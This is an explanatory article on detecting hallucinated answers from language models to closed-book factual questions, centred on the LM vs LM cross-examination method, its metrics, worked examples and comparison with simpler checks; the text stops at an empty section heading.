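# Cross-examining language models to detect hallucinated answers to closed-book questions

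## Closed-book questions, hallucinated answers and the detection task

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Training leaves many facts in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and users can ask for those facts in ordinary language. Closed-book question answering is the task of answering factual questions from the parameters alone, without documents or search. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), by analogy with school exams in which students must answer from memory. A system that looks through an encyclopedia before it answers is like a student in an open-book exam.

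An open-book system can usually show the passage it used, so readers can check its answer, but a closed-book model has no passage to show. It also produces realistic-looking answers when it is unsure, as Roberts and colleagues noted of their own model. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked who directed the film *The White Suit* and named Sachin Kundalkar, but the director was Lazar Ristovski. Kundalkar does make films, and a correct answer would have differed only in the name, so someone who has never heard of the film cannot tell that the answer is wrong without looking it up.

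Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, though they define the word differently. In early work on text generation, it meant output that departs from a source document. Closed-book questions have no source document, so for them it means a definite answer that is factually wrong. A reply of "I don't know" is an abstention, not a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for the same distinction in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, because an expression of doubt gives the reader a cue to check the answer and a confident error does not. They also count hedged guesses ("I am not sure but maybe ...") as expressions of uncertainty. Not everyone does, so two studies of the same model can count different numbers of hallucinations.

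### The question sets

Experiments on this subject repeatedly use the same four datasets, and later work added a fifth, harder one. Each item pairs a question with a reference answer that researchers can use to mark the model's answer.

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) is a set of sentences, each with a gap for the model to fill. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built it mostly from triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), the form in which the free database Wikidata stores its facts. They wrote one template by hand for each relation. For example, the answer to "Bailey Peninsula is located in ___" is Antarctica. The sentence gives the model little context, and Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that a different template for the same relation can produce better or worse answers, so they treat a model's score as a lower bound on what it has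 stored. Some gaps also have more than one correct answer. The reference answer for "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___" is Uganda, but many other countries would make the sentence true.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collects nearly 96,000 questions by quiz writers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). Quiz questions tend to contain several clues. In a sample of 200, Joshi and colleagues found a time frame in 34% and a comparison, such as "largest", in 9%. Some clues are unnecessary. One question describes a man who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah and founded Salt Lake City, though the last fact is enough to identify Brigham Young. The dataset originally came with documents for a system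 to read, which closed-book experiments leave out.

Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into a web search engine, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" (jet-black). Much of their difficulty comes from the fact that nobody wrote them with a marking scheme in mind. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand a batch of answers that automatic marking had counted as wrong and found that some were correct. The only reference answer to the question of where the US launches space shuttles from was "florida", so the marking rejected the Kennedy Space Center. The correct answer to "who is the secretary of state for northern ireland" depends on the year someone asks.

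The question about *The White Suit* comes from PopQA. Mallen and colleagues drew about 14,000 facts from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as author, capital and place of birth, and turned each into a question using a fixed template, such as "Who was the director of ...?" They chose subjects across the whole range of fame, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, because older question sets lean towards famous people and places. An obscure subject probably appears rarely in the training text. The templated questions can be ambiguous because they identify the subject only by name. The answer to "In what country is Pierre?" is the United States, because Pierre is a city in South Dakota, but nothing in the question identifies the city.

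OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, when the older sets had become easy for the leading models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid annotators wrote its 4,326 questions. For each draft question, an annotator looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and it stayed in the set only if the two agreed. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, so the questions use "which city" or "what year" instead of "where" or "when". One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno).

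SimpleQA grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, whereas the older sets have only two grades. An abstention counts as not attempted. A hedged answer that contradicts the reference counts as incorrect, and on this point Wei and colleagues differ from Kim and colleagues. After a third annotator had answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items were faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cut the set to 1,000 questions to remove wrong reference answers and near-duplicates and to correct an uneven spread of topics.

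### Judging an answer without looking it up

In the detection task, a detector is given a question and the model's answer and must decide whether the answer is false, without consulting a document, a database or a search engine. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) have the detector judge a claim, which is the model's answer written as a statement that can be true or false. For a LAMA item, the completed sentence is already a claim. For an ordinary question, they instruct the model to phrase its answer as one, so "Sachin Kundalkar" would become "*The White Suit* was directed by Sachin Kundalkar". The detector rejects a claim when it judges the claim false.

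Only the researcher sees the reference answer, and uses it afterwards to score the detector. Cohen and colleagues labelled a claim true if it contained the reference answer or an alias, such as "FC Tottenham" for "Tottenham Hotspur". They then read every claim that failed this match, corrected the wrong labels and dropped the unclear claims. They did not review the claims that passed, so a false sentence that happened to contain the right name would still be labelled true.

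Without outside sources, the detector can still ask the model further questions. A false answer should fit badly with the model's other answers, because true statements about the same subject agree with one another and an answer that merely sounds right need not agree with them. For example, the detector could ask GPT-3 which country entered *The White Suit* for the Academy Awards and who played the lead. The film was Serbia's entry, and Ristovski both directed it and played the lead. If the model has stored those facts, its replies will point to Serbian cinema and fit poorly with an Indian director. Cohen and colleagues took the idea from the cross-examination of witnesses in court, and they treat inconsistency as a sign that the model was uncertain of its first claim.

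This is an assumption, and only experiments can show how often it holds. Logic gives it limited support. Two contradictory answers cannot both be true, but the contradiction does not show which is false, and the follow-up answers come from the same unreliable memory as the first. A model can also be right at first and wrong later. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) describes models that give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but fail to give the same date in a longer text about his life. A detector that treated every such mismatch as proof of error would reject the correct first answer.

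A more serious problem for cross-examination is that a false answer can be consistent with everything else the model produces. This can happen if the training text repeated a mistake, or if the model bases its later answers on its first one. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for a confident error that can't be corrected by rewording the question, changing the instructions or changing the sampling settings. The wrong answer may still vary, so some of these errors may show up as inconsistency, but a questioner will find no inconsistency when the wrong answer stays the same.

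### Precision, recall and F1

A detector can reject a false claim (a catch), accept a false claim (a miss), reject a true claim (a false alarm) or accept a true claim. A miss leaves one reader with a falsehood, and a false alarm deprives another of a correct answer.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Its error share, the fraction of its claims that are false before any detection, is 20%. A detector then checks all 100 claims and rejects 25.

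| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| True claims | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of rejected claims that are false, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of false claims that the detector rejects, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Only 5 of the 75 accepted claims are false, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 7%, but the detector also rejects 10 correct answers.

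Precision and recall are more informative than the number of correct verdicts. The detector in the table gives 85 correct verdicts, but a detector that accepted every claim would still give 80. Its recall would be zero, because it would catch no false claims.

F1 combines the two figures in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller figure. A detector that rejected only one claim, correctly, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%, which gives an ordinary average above 50% but an F1 just under 10%. F1 also shifts with the error share, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

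These definitions treat false claims as the target of detection. SimpleQA also has an F-score, but it rates the model that answers the questions. It combines the share of all questions the model answered correctly with the share it answered correctly among those it attempted, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

### Verdicts and scores

Some detectors return a yes or a no. Such a detector has a single precision and recall on a given dataset, and making it stricter or more lenient requires changing the detector itself. Others return a score for each claim, and someone has to choose a cut-off for rejecting claims. The rule rejects claims above the cut-off if the score is an error score, where higher means more likely false. If it is a confidence score, the rule rejects or withholds claims below the cut-off, which is then called the confidence threshold.

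Moving the cut-off trades one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose the detector in the example had in fact produced error scores between 0 and 1, and that the table above came from a cut-off of 0.5. Two other settings might have given the results in the first and last rows here:

| Reject above | Claims rejected | False claims among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45% | 60% |
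| 0.5 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 90% | 60% |

The strictest and loosest settings have the same F1 but make different kinds of mistakes. At 0.8, the detector almost never flags a true claim, but it misses more than half of the errors. At 0.3, it misses only two errors but wrongly flags 22 correct answers. The best setting therefore depends on the application, and would differ between a medical help line and a pub quiz.

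Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to evaluate the scores without choosing a cut-off. The curve plots recall against the share of true claims wrongly rejected as the cut-off varies. The area under it is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right one. The example has 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones, which gives 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. If the wrong answer has the higher score in 1,408 of them, and there are no ties, AUROC is 0.88. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

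AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well on it even if its scores make no sense as probabilities. Unlike F1, AUROC does not shift with the share of wrong answers. Users of the detector must still choose a cut-off, normally by trying several on questions with known answers, and a cut-off that works for one model or dataset may work poorly for another.

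## How one model cross-examines another: the 2023 LM vs LM experiment

The detector in *LM vs LM* labels each claim "correct" or "incorrect", so users do not have to choose a cut-off. It uses two language models, an examinee that made the claim and an examiner that questions the examinee and then chooses the label. Cohen and colleagues steered both models with prompts, the written instructions a model receives along with the text it works on, and did not train either model for the task.

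The researchers tried three pairings. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) examined its own claims, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) examined its own, and ChatGPT also examined the claims of LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model from Meta. They used 1,000 random questions from each of four datasets, LAMA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA.

### From the claim to the verdict

An examination starts with a claim that the examinee has produced in answer to a question, such as "Augustus was the first Roman Emperor to sport a beard". The examiner then receives a set-up prompt containing the claim and a request for questions that would test it. Cohen and colleagues gave GPT-3 a more adversarial prompt than they gave ChatGPT. They told GPT-3 to imagine trying to prove someone's claim wrong and let it ask anything. They told ChatGPT to verify the claim from background information and to keep asking short questions for as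 long as it was unsure. They did not try both wordings on the same model, so some of the difference between the two examiners may come from their prompts.

The examinee then receives the questions, with an instruction to answer them "regarding your claim". Its context includes the original claim and, in later rounds, its earlier answers. This makes consistency easier than if it saw each question alone, because it can repeat that text.

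Next, the examiner reads the answers and replies yes or no to a prompt asking whether it has any follow-up questions. If it replies yes, another prompt asks for the questions, and the examinee answers them. The loop ends when the examiner replies no or after five turns. When ChatGPT examined its own claims, it asked an average of 7.0 questions per examination, with 1.9 follow-up rounds. GPT-3 averaged 6.4 questions, with 1.3 follow-up rounds. The number of questions varied widely between claims.

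For the verdict, the examiner gets the claim again with the full record of questions and answers. Cohen and colleagues prompt it to conclude, based on "the interviewee's answers", whether the claim is correct or incorrect. They then search the reply for one of those two words or an equivalent, such as "false" or "is not true".

### When the examiner does not decide

Sometimes the reply contains no verdict. This happened in 14.8% of examinations when ChatGPT examined itself, in 9.1% when GPT-3 examined itself and in 10.3% when ChatGPT examined LLaMA. Cohen and colleagues count every such case as a rejection.

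The rule can only raise recall, because each inconclusive verdict on a false claim becomes a catch. It usually lowers precision, because each inconclusive verdict on a true claim becomes a false alarm. The invented detector from the previous section rejected 25 of 100 claims, 15 of them false. Suppose 10 of those rejections were really inconclusive verdicts, 4 on false claims and 6 on true ones. If the rule had accepted those 10 claims instead, the detector would have rejected 15 claims, 11 of them false. Precision would have been 73% instead of 60%, and recall 55% instead of 75%.

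How much the rule lowers precision depends on how often the examiner fails to decide about true claims. Cohen and colleagues do not report this, but their other figures limit how often it could have happened with ChatGPT. Averaged over the four datasets, true claims that ChatGPT wrongly rejected made up at most about 7% of all its claims, and inconclusive verdicts made up nearly 15%. Even if all the wrong rejections came from inconclusive verdicts, more than half of the inconclusive verdicts must have concerned false claims, although only about 36% of ChatGPT's claims were false.

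An inconclusive verdict was therefore itself a sign of error, so the rule probably reduced precision less than it would have if such verdicts had been random. By the same calculation, though, more than a quarter of the errors ChatGPT caught were counted only because of the rule, as the examiner never concluded that those claims were false.

### Three runs, and one model in two roles

The result of a single examination depends partly on chance. A model usually generates text by sampling, drawing each next word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so a second run can produce different questions. In a majority-vote variant, Cohen and colleagues examine the same claim three times with the same pair of models, sampling the follow-up questions again each time, and reject the claim if at least two runs reject it.

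Voting removes only the errors that vary between runs. If each run independently has a 70% chance of catching a false claim, at least two of the three runs will catch it about 78% of the time. But if 70% of false claims fail every examination and the other 30% pass every time, the vote still catches only 70%. The vote raised both precision and recall for every pairing and dataset, so some of the errors in single examinations were due to chance.

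The same model can be both examiner and examinee because the prompt alone sets the role, and nothing carries over between calls except the text the researchers include. Cohen and colleagues consider this a cleaner test than using two different models, because the examiner and examinee then have the same knowledge. A better-informed examiner could reject claims from its own memory, and its success would show little about the examinee's consistency. The pairing of ChatGPT with LLaMA is open to this objection because ChatGPT answered 77% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and LLaMA only 48%.

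Even when one model plays both roles, the examiner could still judge the claim by how plausible it looks and pay little attention to the answers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this in the version they presented at the EMNLP conference in December 2023, and add that further analysis is needed to establish whether the examiner uses the examination in its decision. One way to find out would be to alter the examinee's answers and see whether the verdict changes, but they did not try this.

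### Augustus's beard and the corners of an octahedron

ChatGPT, acting as both examiner and examinee, correctly identified the claim about Augustus as false after one round of five questions. The examiner asked who Augustus was, what a Roman emperor was, whether emperors commonly wore beards, who the previous emperors were, and whether any records or paintings showed Augustus with a beard. The examinee replied that most emperors were clean-shaven because Romans associated beards with barbarians. It reported no known record or painting of a bearded Augustus, and added that Augustus encouraged a clean-shaven look among his advisers. The examiner cited these points when it rejected the claim.

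The examinee evidently had the information needed to show that its claim was wrong, but had not used it in its first answer. Cross-examination works best in such cases. The examiner did not have to identify the first bearded emperor, and neither model named one.

ChatGPT did worse on the claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners, when it actually has six. The examiner asked what an octahedron is, how many faces, edges and vertices it has, and whether all the vertices are the same distance from the centre. The examinee correctly said it has eight triangular faces and 12 edges, but repeated that it has eight vertices and added that three edges meet at each, and the examiner accepted the false claim about the number of vertices.

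These numbers agree with one another surprisingly well. Eight vertices with three edges each give 12 edges, since each edge joins two vertices, and this matches the examinee's count. Eight triangles have 24 corners, which make eight vertices if three corners meet at each. To find the error, an examiner would have needed a less obvious check, such as Euler's formula. In any convex solid, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2. A real octahedron gives 6 − 12 + 8 = 2. The examinee's figures give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, and would fit two separate triangular pyramids.

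The examiner should have doubted the answer to the last question, even without knowing any geometry. The examinee stated that an octahedron has two types of vertices, some at the corners and others at the centre of each face. That would make well over eight vertices, and a point in the middle of a flat face is not a vertex. The examination failed partly because the examinee repeated its mistake, and partly because the examiner overlooked the contradiction in the examinee's answers when it gave its verdict.

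### Ben Findon's song

Another claim was that the Irish songwriter and musician Ben Findon wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing", a 1979 hit for the Nolan Sisters. Under questioning, the examinee, ChatGPT, listed three writers, Findon, Mike Myers and Robert Puzey, and described Findon as British. The examiner asked for more sources crediting Findon, and the examinee named several, including the music database AllMusic and the rights organisation BMI. The examiner rejected the claim because Findon was only one of the co-writers.

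Whether this counts as a success depends on how the claim is labelled. In their May 2023 preprint, Cohen and colleagues described the claim as correct, which would make the rejection a false alarm. In the conference version, they described it as only partly correct, said it was labelled incorrect, and presented the examination as a success. They reported the same precision and recall in both versions. Either label is defensible. Findon did write the song, but the claim leaves out two other people and, if the examinee's later answer is right, gets his nationality wrong.

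The examiner did not mention his nationality, although the clearest mismatch in the record was between "Irish" in the claim and "British" in the answer. Instead, it objected to the missing co-writers, a standard it did not apply consistently. In another examination, ChatGPT judged the claim that the producer of the film *Precious* was Lee Daniels. The examinee listed six producers, including Daniels, and the examiner accepted the claim. Cohen and colleagues count that acceptance as a success too. The prompts don't specify how to treat a claim that is true but incomplete, so the outcome can depend on how strictly the examiner reads the claim.

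### True claims that the examiner rejected

Two examinations by GPT-3 are clearer examples of false alarms. One concerned the true claim that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. The examiner asked which club he joined that year, and the examinee answered Sporting CP, the club he left. When the examiner asked for proof, the examinee replied that Sporting had released official documents confirming the transfer and that news articles and interviews from the time supported it. The examiner concluded that the original claim was false.

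In the other example, GPT-3 had correctly claimed that the Statue of Freedom stands on top of the United States Capitol. The examinee described a bronze statue of the goddess Freedom, 19 feet 6 inches tall. But when the examiner asked whether people know the figure as the Statue of Freedom, the examinee answered no and called it the Statue of Liberty, and the examiner rejected the claim.

Both examinations found a real contradiction, and in both the original claim was true and the later answers were wrong. GPT-3 resolved both contradictions in favour of the later answers, perhaps because the verdict prompt asks for a conclusion based on those answers. Favouring the later answers gave the right result for the false claim that Igor Stravinsky was a Croatian composer born in Zagreb. When asked where Stravinsky was born, the examinee answered Oranienbaum in Russia, and it added that both his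 parents were Russian. An examiner without outside knowledge would struggle to distinguish this record from Ronaldo's, because in each case one direct question produced an answer that differed from the claim, and the next reply supported the new answer.

### What the examiners asked

To find out how the examiners worked, Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, 48 by GPT-3 and 48 by ChatGPT. For each model and dataset, they took six examinations that ended in the right verdict and six that ended in the wrong one. They found five kinds of question, and an examination could contain several kinds.

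| Kind of question | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the claim | The claim dates the first *Fast and Furious* film to 2001, and the examiner asks in which year it came out | About 60% of examinations |
| Rephrasing an earlier question | The examiner asks twice, in different words, who wrote the screenplay for *Winner* | About half of examinations |
| Checking an implication | The claim is that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, and the examiner asks whether he is known for directing any films | 70% of GPT-3's catches and 87.5% of ChatGPT's |
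| Breaking the claim into steps | The claim is that Edmund is the second oldest Pevensie child in the Narnia books, and the examiner asks for the birth order, the ages and the second name on the list | About 10% of GPT-3's examinations and 75% of ChatGPT's |
| Asking for evidence | The claim is that Bill Blake wrote *Cover Up*, and the examiner asks for documentation | About 30% of examinations |

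The sample contains equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts, so it over-represents failures, and the frequencies would be somewhat different in a typical set of claims.

Rephrasing tests whether the examinee gives the same answer twice. In the preprint's main example, the claim is that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee instead answers Hymenaeus. That answer is enough to expose the inconsistency, though the claim fails partly because of the difference between a god and a goddess, as the examinee also calls Hera the goddess of marriage.

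Checking an implication means testing something that must be true if the claim is true. If Affleck had never directed a film, he could not have directed *The Town*, so a failed implication is good evidence against a claim. A successful one adds little support, because he could have directed other films and not that one.

Breaking a claim into steps makes the examinee state the facts that determine the answer. For example, a model that wrongly names Edmund as the second oldest of the four Pevensie children, when he is the third, may still list them in the right order, and the examiner can find the error by counting. ChatGPT asked such questions in 70% of the cases where it caught a false claim, and GPT-3 in 33%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this may be a main reason ChatGPT was generally the better examiner. That is plausible, but the two models also differed in their set-up prompts and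 in the facts they had learned, so this sample isn't enough to separate the causes.

Requests for evidence look like the weakest of the five, because the examinee's account of the evidence comes from the same memory as the claim. GPT-3 cited official documents and press reports for Ronaldo's imaginary move to Sporting as readily as ChatGPT cited database entries for Findon's real writing credit. An examiner that takes such replies at face value will become more confident in whatever the examinee said last.

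### Wrong answers during the examination

Cohen and colleagues also found that the examinee gave a factually wrong answer to at least one of the examiner's questions in only about 14% of examinations where the original claim was true. In one of these, while defending its claim about *Precious*, ChatGPT wrongly stated that Lee Daniels had won the Academy Award for Best Picture for the film, but the examiner still reached the right verdict.

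Wrong answers were much more common when the claim was false. They appeared in about half of the examinations where the examiner caught a false claim and in about 80% of those where it accepted one. They also appeared in 45% of the examinations where it rejected a true claim.

In about half of the cases where the examiner caught a false claim, the examinee made no mistake under questioning, and its true answers exposed the claim, as with Stravinsky. The examinee also made no mistake in about a fifth of the accepted false claims, where the examiner either asked the wrong questions or failed to see what the answers implied. More than half of the rejected true claims had no wrong answer behind them, so the examiner must have misread good answers, applied too strict a standard or failed to give a verdict, which counts as a rejection. The sample has only 48 failed examinations, split between accepted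 false claims and rejected true ones, so a few different cases would change these percentages noticeably.

The examiner accepted many false claims. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in these cases the examinee may have stored a large set of wrong facts that fit together, which makes it hard for the examiner to find an inconsistency.

Their procedure allows another explanation, because the examinee's claim is still in its prompt when it answers. The model may have stored no other false information, and may generate the supporting errors to match the claim. The octahedron example could fit either explanation. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask the model the same questions in a new conversation without the claim. If the wrong answers disappeared, the claim in the prompt would be the likely cause. Cohen and colleagues did not make this comparison, and later work has studied repeated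 errors more directly.

*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) includes a dialogue that shows how a model can produce a defence of a wrong answer during questioning. The question, from a dataset of conversations about written passages, was when a library had moved its Secret Archives out of the main collection. The model wrongly answered 2014. Several turns later, it said that the separation happened in the early 17th century and that this contradicted 2014. In the next turn, it reinterpreted "moved" as putting material online and returned to 2014. If the questioning had stopped one turn earlier, it would have ended with the error exposed.

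### Cost, capable examiners and faulty reasoning

Cohen and colleagues state three limits of the method, the first being the number of model calls it needs. If the examinee answers each batch of questions in one message, an examination with two follow-up rounds takes ten calls: one for the first questions, one for the answers, three for each follow-up round, one for the examiner to reply that it has no more questions, and one for the verdict. A majority vote takes about 30. Asking a model whether it is sure of its answer takes one. The difference matters little for a single claim, but it matters for a service that checks millions of answers.

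Both models must also be able to follow instructions and reason over a fairly long text, and the examiner needs these skills most. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues found these skills mostly in models with more than 10 billion parameters. LLaMA-7B worked as an examinee but did so poorly as an examiner that they left out those results. They suggest it had too little training in following instructions.

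Finally, a flaw in the examiner's reasoning can lead to a wrong verdict even when the examinee's answers are good. Cohen and colleagues reply that the method still improves detection on average, and they leave safeguards to later work. One possible safeguard is to give the examiner less to decide at the end. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that checks a model's explanations of its answers to multiple-choice questions. The system writes only yes-or-no follow-up questions and uses the explanation to determine beforehand how a consistent model would answer each one. A separate checker then compares the actual replies with the expected ones. With this design, an examiner could not have overlooked the mismatch between an Irish and a British Ben Findon if one of its questions had asked about his nationality.

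## How well cross-examination detects errors compared with simpler checks

One cross-examination takes about ten model calls, and a vote over three takes about thirty. The extra calls are only worthwhile if the method finds many errors that a single extra question would miss. Cohen and colleagues compared it with four simpler checks, using the same 1,000 questions per dataset and the same three examinees, ChatGPT, GPT-3 and LLaMA-7B. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores can be used to rank the checks on those models but not to estimate how often current models make errors.

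### The four simpler checks

The simplest check, "Are you sure?", is to ask the model right after it makes a claim whether it is sure the claim is correct. The model is told to answer yes or no, and a "no" counts as a rejection.

The "I don't know" check instead repeats the original question with an added instruction to reply only "I don't know" if the model is not sure of the answer. If the model abstains, Cohen and colleagues reject its earlier claim, which it made without that option. If it gives any answer, they accept the earlier claim, apparently even when the new answer is different. The check's score therefore measures how well abstention predicts errors in the original answers. A user who offered the option from the start would see a somewhat different set of answers.

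A third check also gives the model the option of answering "Don't know", but does so through examples. Before the real question, the prompt shows the model several other questions, some paired with the reference answer and others with "Don't know". Cohen and colleagues took the "Don't know" questions from a separate set that the model had answered wrongly, reasoning that it probably did not know those answers.

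The last check rejects an answer if the model gives it too low a probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the sequence likelihood. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36, so a threshold of 0.4 would reject the answer. Every extra token lowers the product, so a long name can score below a short one even when the model is equally sure of both. Cohen and colleagues counted only the answer's tokens, because the rest of the claim mostly repeats the question, and chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on training questions.

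Unlike cross-examination, the worked examples and the threshold both require questions with known answers. The comparison for ChatGPT covers only two of the four simpler checks, because OpenAI did not release the model's token probabilities and ChatGPT often failed to follow the task when given worked examples.

### ChatGPT's TriviaQA answers in counts

ChatGPT answered 77.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so a set of 1,000 claims has 772 true ones and 228 false ones. Applying the published precision and recall to those totals gives the counts below. They are approximate, partly because Cohen and colleagues dropped some unclear claims.

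| Check | False claims caught (of 228) | True claims rejected (of 772) | Error share among accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 41 | 10 | 19.7% |
| "I don't know" | 152 | 160 | 11.1% |
| One cross-examination | 163 | 34 | 8.1% |
| Majority vote of three | 184 | 34 | 5.6% |

When asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT answered yes for about 949 of its 1,000 claims. Of the claims for which it answered no, 80% were false, close to the majority vote's precision of 84.5%. But the check missed more than four-fifths of the errors, so the claims it accepted were almost as likely to be false as the full set.

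With the "I don't know" option, the check caught nearly four times as many errors, but it also rejected 160 correct answers, more than the false ones it caught. ChatGPT had evidently stored many facts that it did not state when the prompt allowed it to abstain.

Cross-examination caught slightly more errors than the "I don't know" check and raised about a fifth as many false alarms. Adding the vote caught 21 more errors without rejecting any more true claims. About one in 18 accepted claims was still false, compared with more than one in five claims before any check.

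Cohen and colleagues also tried asking "Are you sure?" first and then cross-examining only the claims that failed this check. This takes little compute because most claims pass the first check, but it can only catch errors that the first check also catches. On TriviaQA it caught about 24 errors, fewer than "Are you sure?" alone, and still rejected about nine true claims. They did not report results for rejecting claims that failed either check.

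All four simpler checks were tested on GPT-3, which got 258 of the TriviaQA questions wrong. The plain "I don't know" instruction caught about 118 of those errors but also rejected 128 true claims. Adding worked examples raised the errors caught to 128 and cut the true claims rejected to 53. The majority vote caught 186 errors and rejected 38 true claims, while the confidence threshold caught 218 errors but rejected 332 true claims.

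That last comparison is not quite fair to the threshold method, because Cohen and colleagues tuned the threshold for F1 and reported only one setting, which happened to be very strict. A more lenient threshold would have caught fewer errors but rejected far fewer true claims. A proper comparison would count the errors caught by a threshold that also rejected 38 true claims, but the published figures do not allow this.

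### A detector that rejects everything

The next table gives F1 for every model and dataset, recalculated from precision and recall where the printed score does not match them. The column for simpler checks gives the best score among the checks run on that model, which was "I don't know" for ChatGPT and either the confidence threshold or the worked examples for the other two models. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the score of a hypothetical detector that rejects every claim.

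| Examinee and dataset | Error share | Best simpler check | One examination | Vote of three | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, LAMA | 19.1% | 50.7 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 32.1 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 22.8% | 56.2 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 37.1 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 46.7% | 61.6 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 63.7 |
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 54.4% | 65.2 | 80.2 | 85.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-3, LAMA | 20.2% | 56.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 33.6 |
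| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 25.8% | 58.3 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3, Natural Questions | 49.9% | 63.4 | 68.5 | 78.0 | 66.6 |
| GPT-3, PopQA | 56.1% | 64.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA, LAMA | 46.1% | 64.0 | 73.0 | 78.1 | 63.1 |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 51.6% | 68.4 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 68.1 |
| LLaMA, Natural Questions | 66.2% | 63.9 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| LLaMA, PopQA | 75.1% | 58.6 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 85.8 |

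The last column follows from the definitions. A detector that rejects every claim catches every false one, so its recall is 1. The share of its rejections that are false is simply the error share, q, so its precision is q. Putting both into the formula for F1 gives:

F1 = 2 × q × 1 / (q + 1) = 2q / (1 + q)

A detector that flags every answer as wrong has an F1 of 33% when 20% of the examinee's answers are wrong, 67% when 50% are wrong and 86% when 75% are wrong. Its F1 rises with the examinee's error rate even though it can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

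For LLaMA, this simpler check beats cross-examination on the two hardest datasets, scoring 85.8 against 82.5 on PopQA and 79.7 against 78.7 on Natural Questions, even though cross-examination had three runs and ChatGPT as its examiner. For GPT-3 on PopQA, a single cross-examination beats the simpler check by only 0.3 points. On TriviaQA and LAMA, the simpler check scores at least ten points below the majority vote of cross-examinations for every model, and more than 35 points below it for ChatGPT and GPT-3.

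High F1 scores on PopQA are weak evidence that a detector works, and outperforming the baselines there means little if they don't include rejecting every answer. The simpler checks did worse than cross-examination. On Natural Questions and PopQA, even the best of them scored below rejecting every answer for all three models.

Cross-examination did help separate LLaMA's correct answers from its wrong ones. On PopQA, the vote kept about 172 of the 249 correct answers and removed about 581 of the 751 wrong ones, whereas a detector that rejects everything would have kept no correct answers. But about half of the answers the vote accepted were still wrong, too many for the result to be trustworthy.

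The vote had almost the same F1 for ChatGPT on TriviaQA (82.6) as for LLaMA on PopQA (82.5), but it was much better at separating true claims from false ones for ChatGPT. It rejected 81% of ChatGPT's false claims and only 4% of its true ones, compared with 77% and 31% for LLaMA. The F1 scores don't reflect this difference because most of LLaMA's claims were false.

AUROC does not have this weakness, because rejecting everything always gives 0.5. A verdict can be treated as an error score of 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance. Many pairs of a wrong and a right answer then get the same score, and each such tie counts as half. AUROC is then (1 + recall − share of true claims rejected) / 2, which gives 0.88 for ChatGPT on TriviaQA and 0.73 for LLaMA on PopQA.

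Newer comparisons tend to report AUROC directly. For example, *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.79 on TriviaQA for semantic entropy with Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The paper compares about a dozen methods, but cross-examination is not one of them. The 0.79 is not comparable with the 0.88 for ChatGPT because the models, answers and labels all differ.

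### How strong the rivals were

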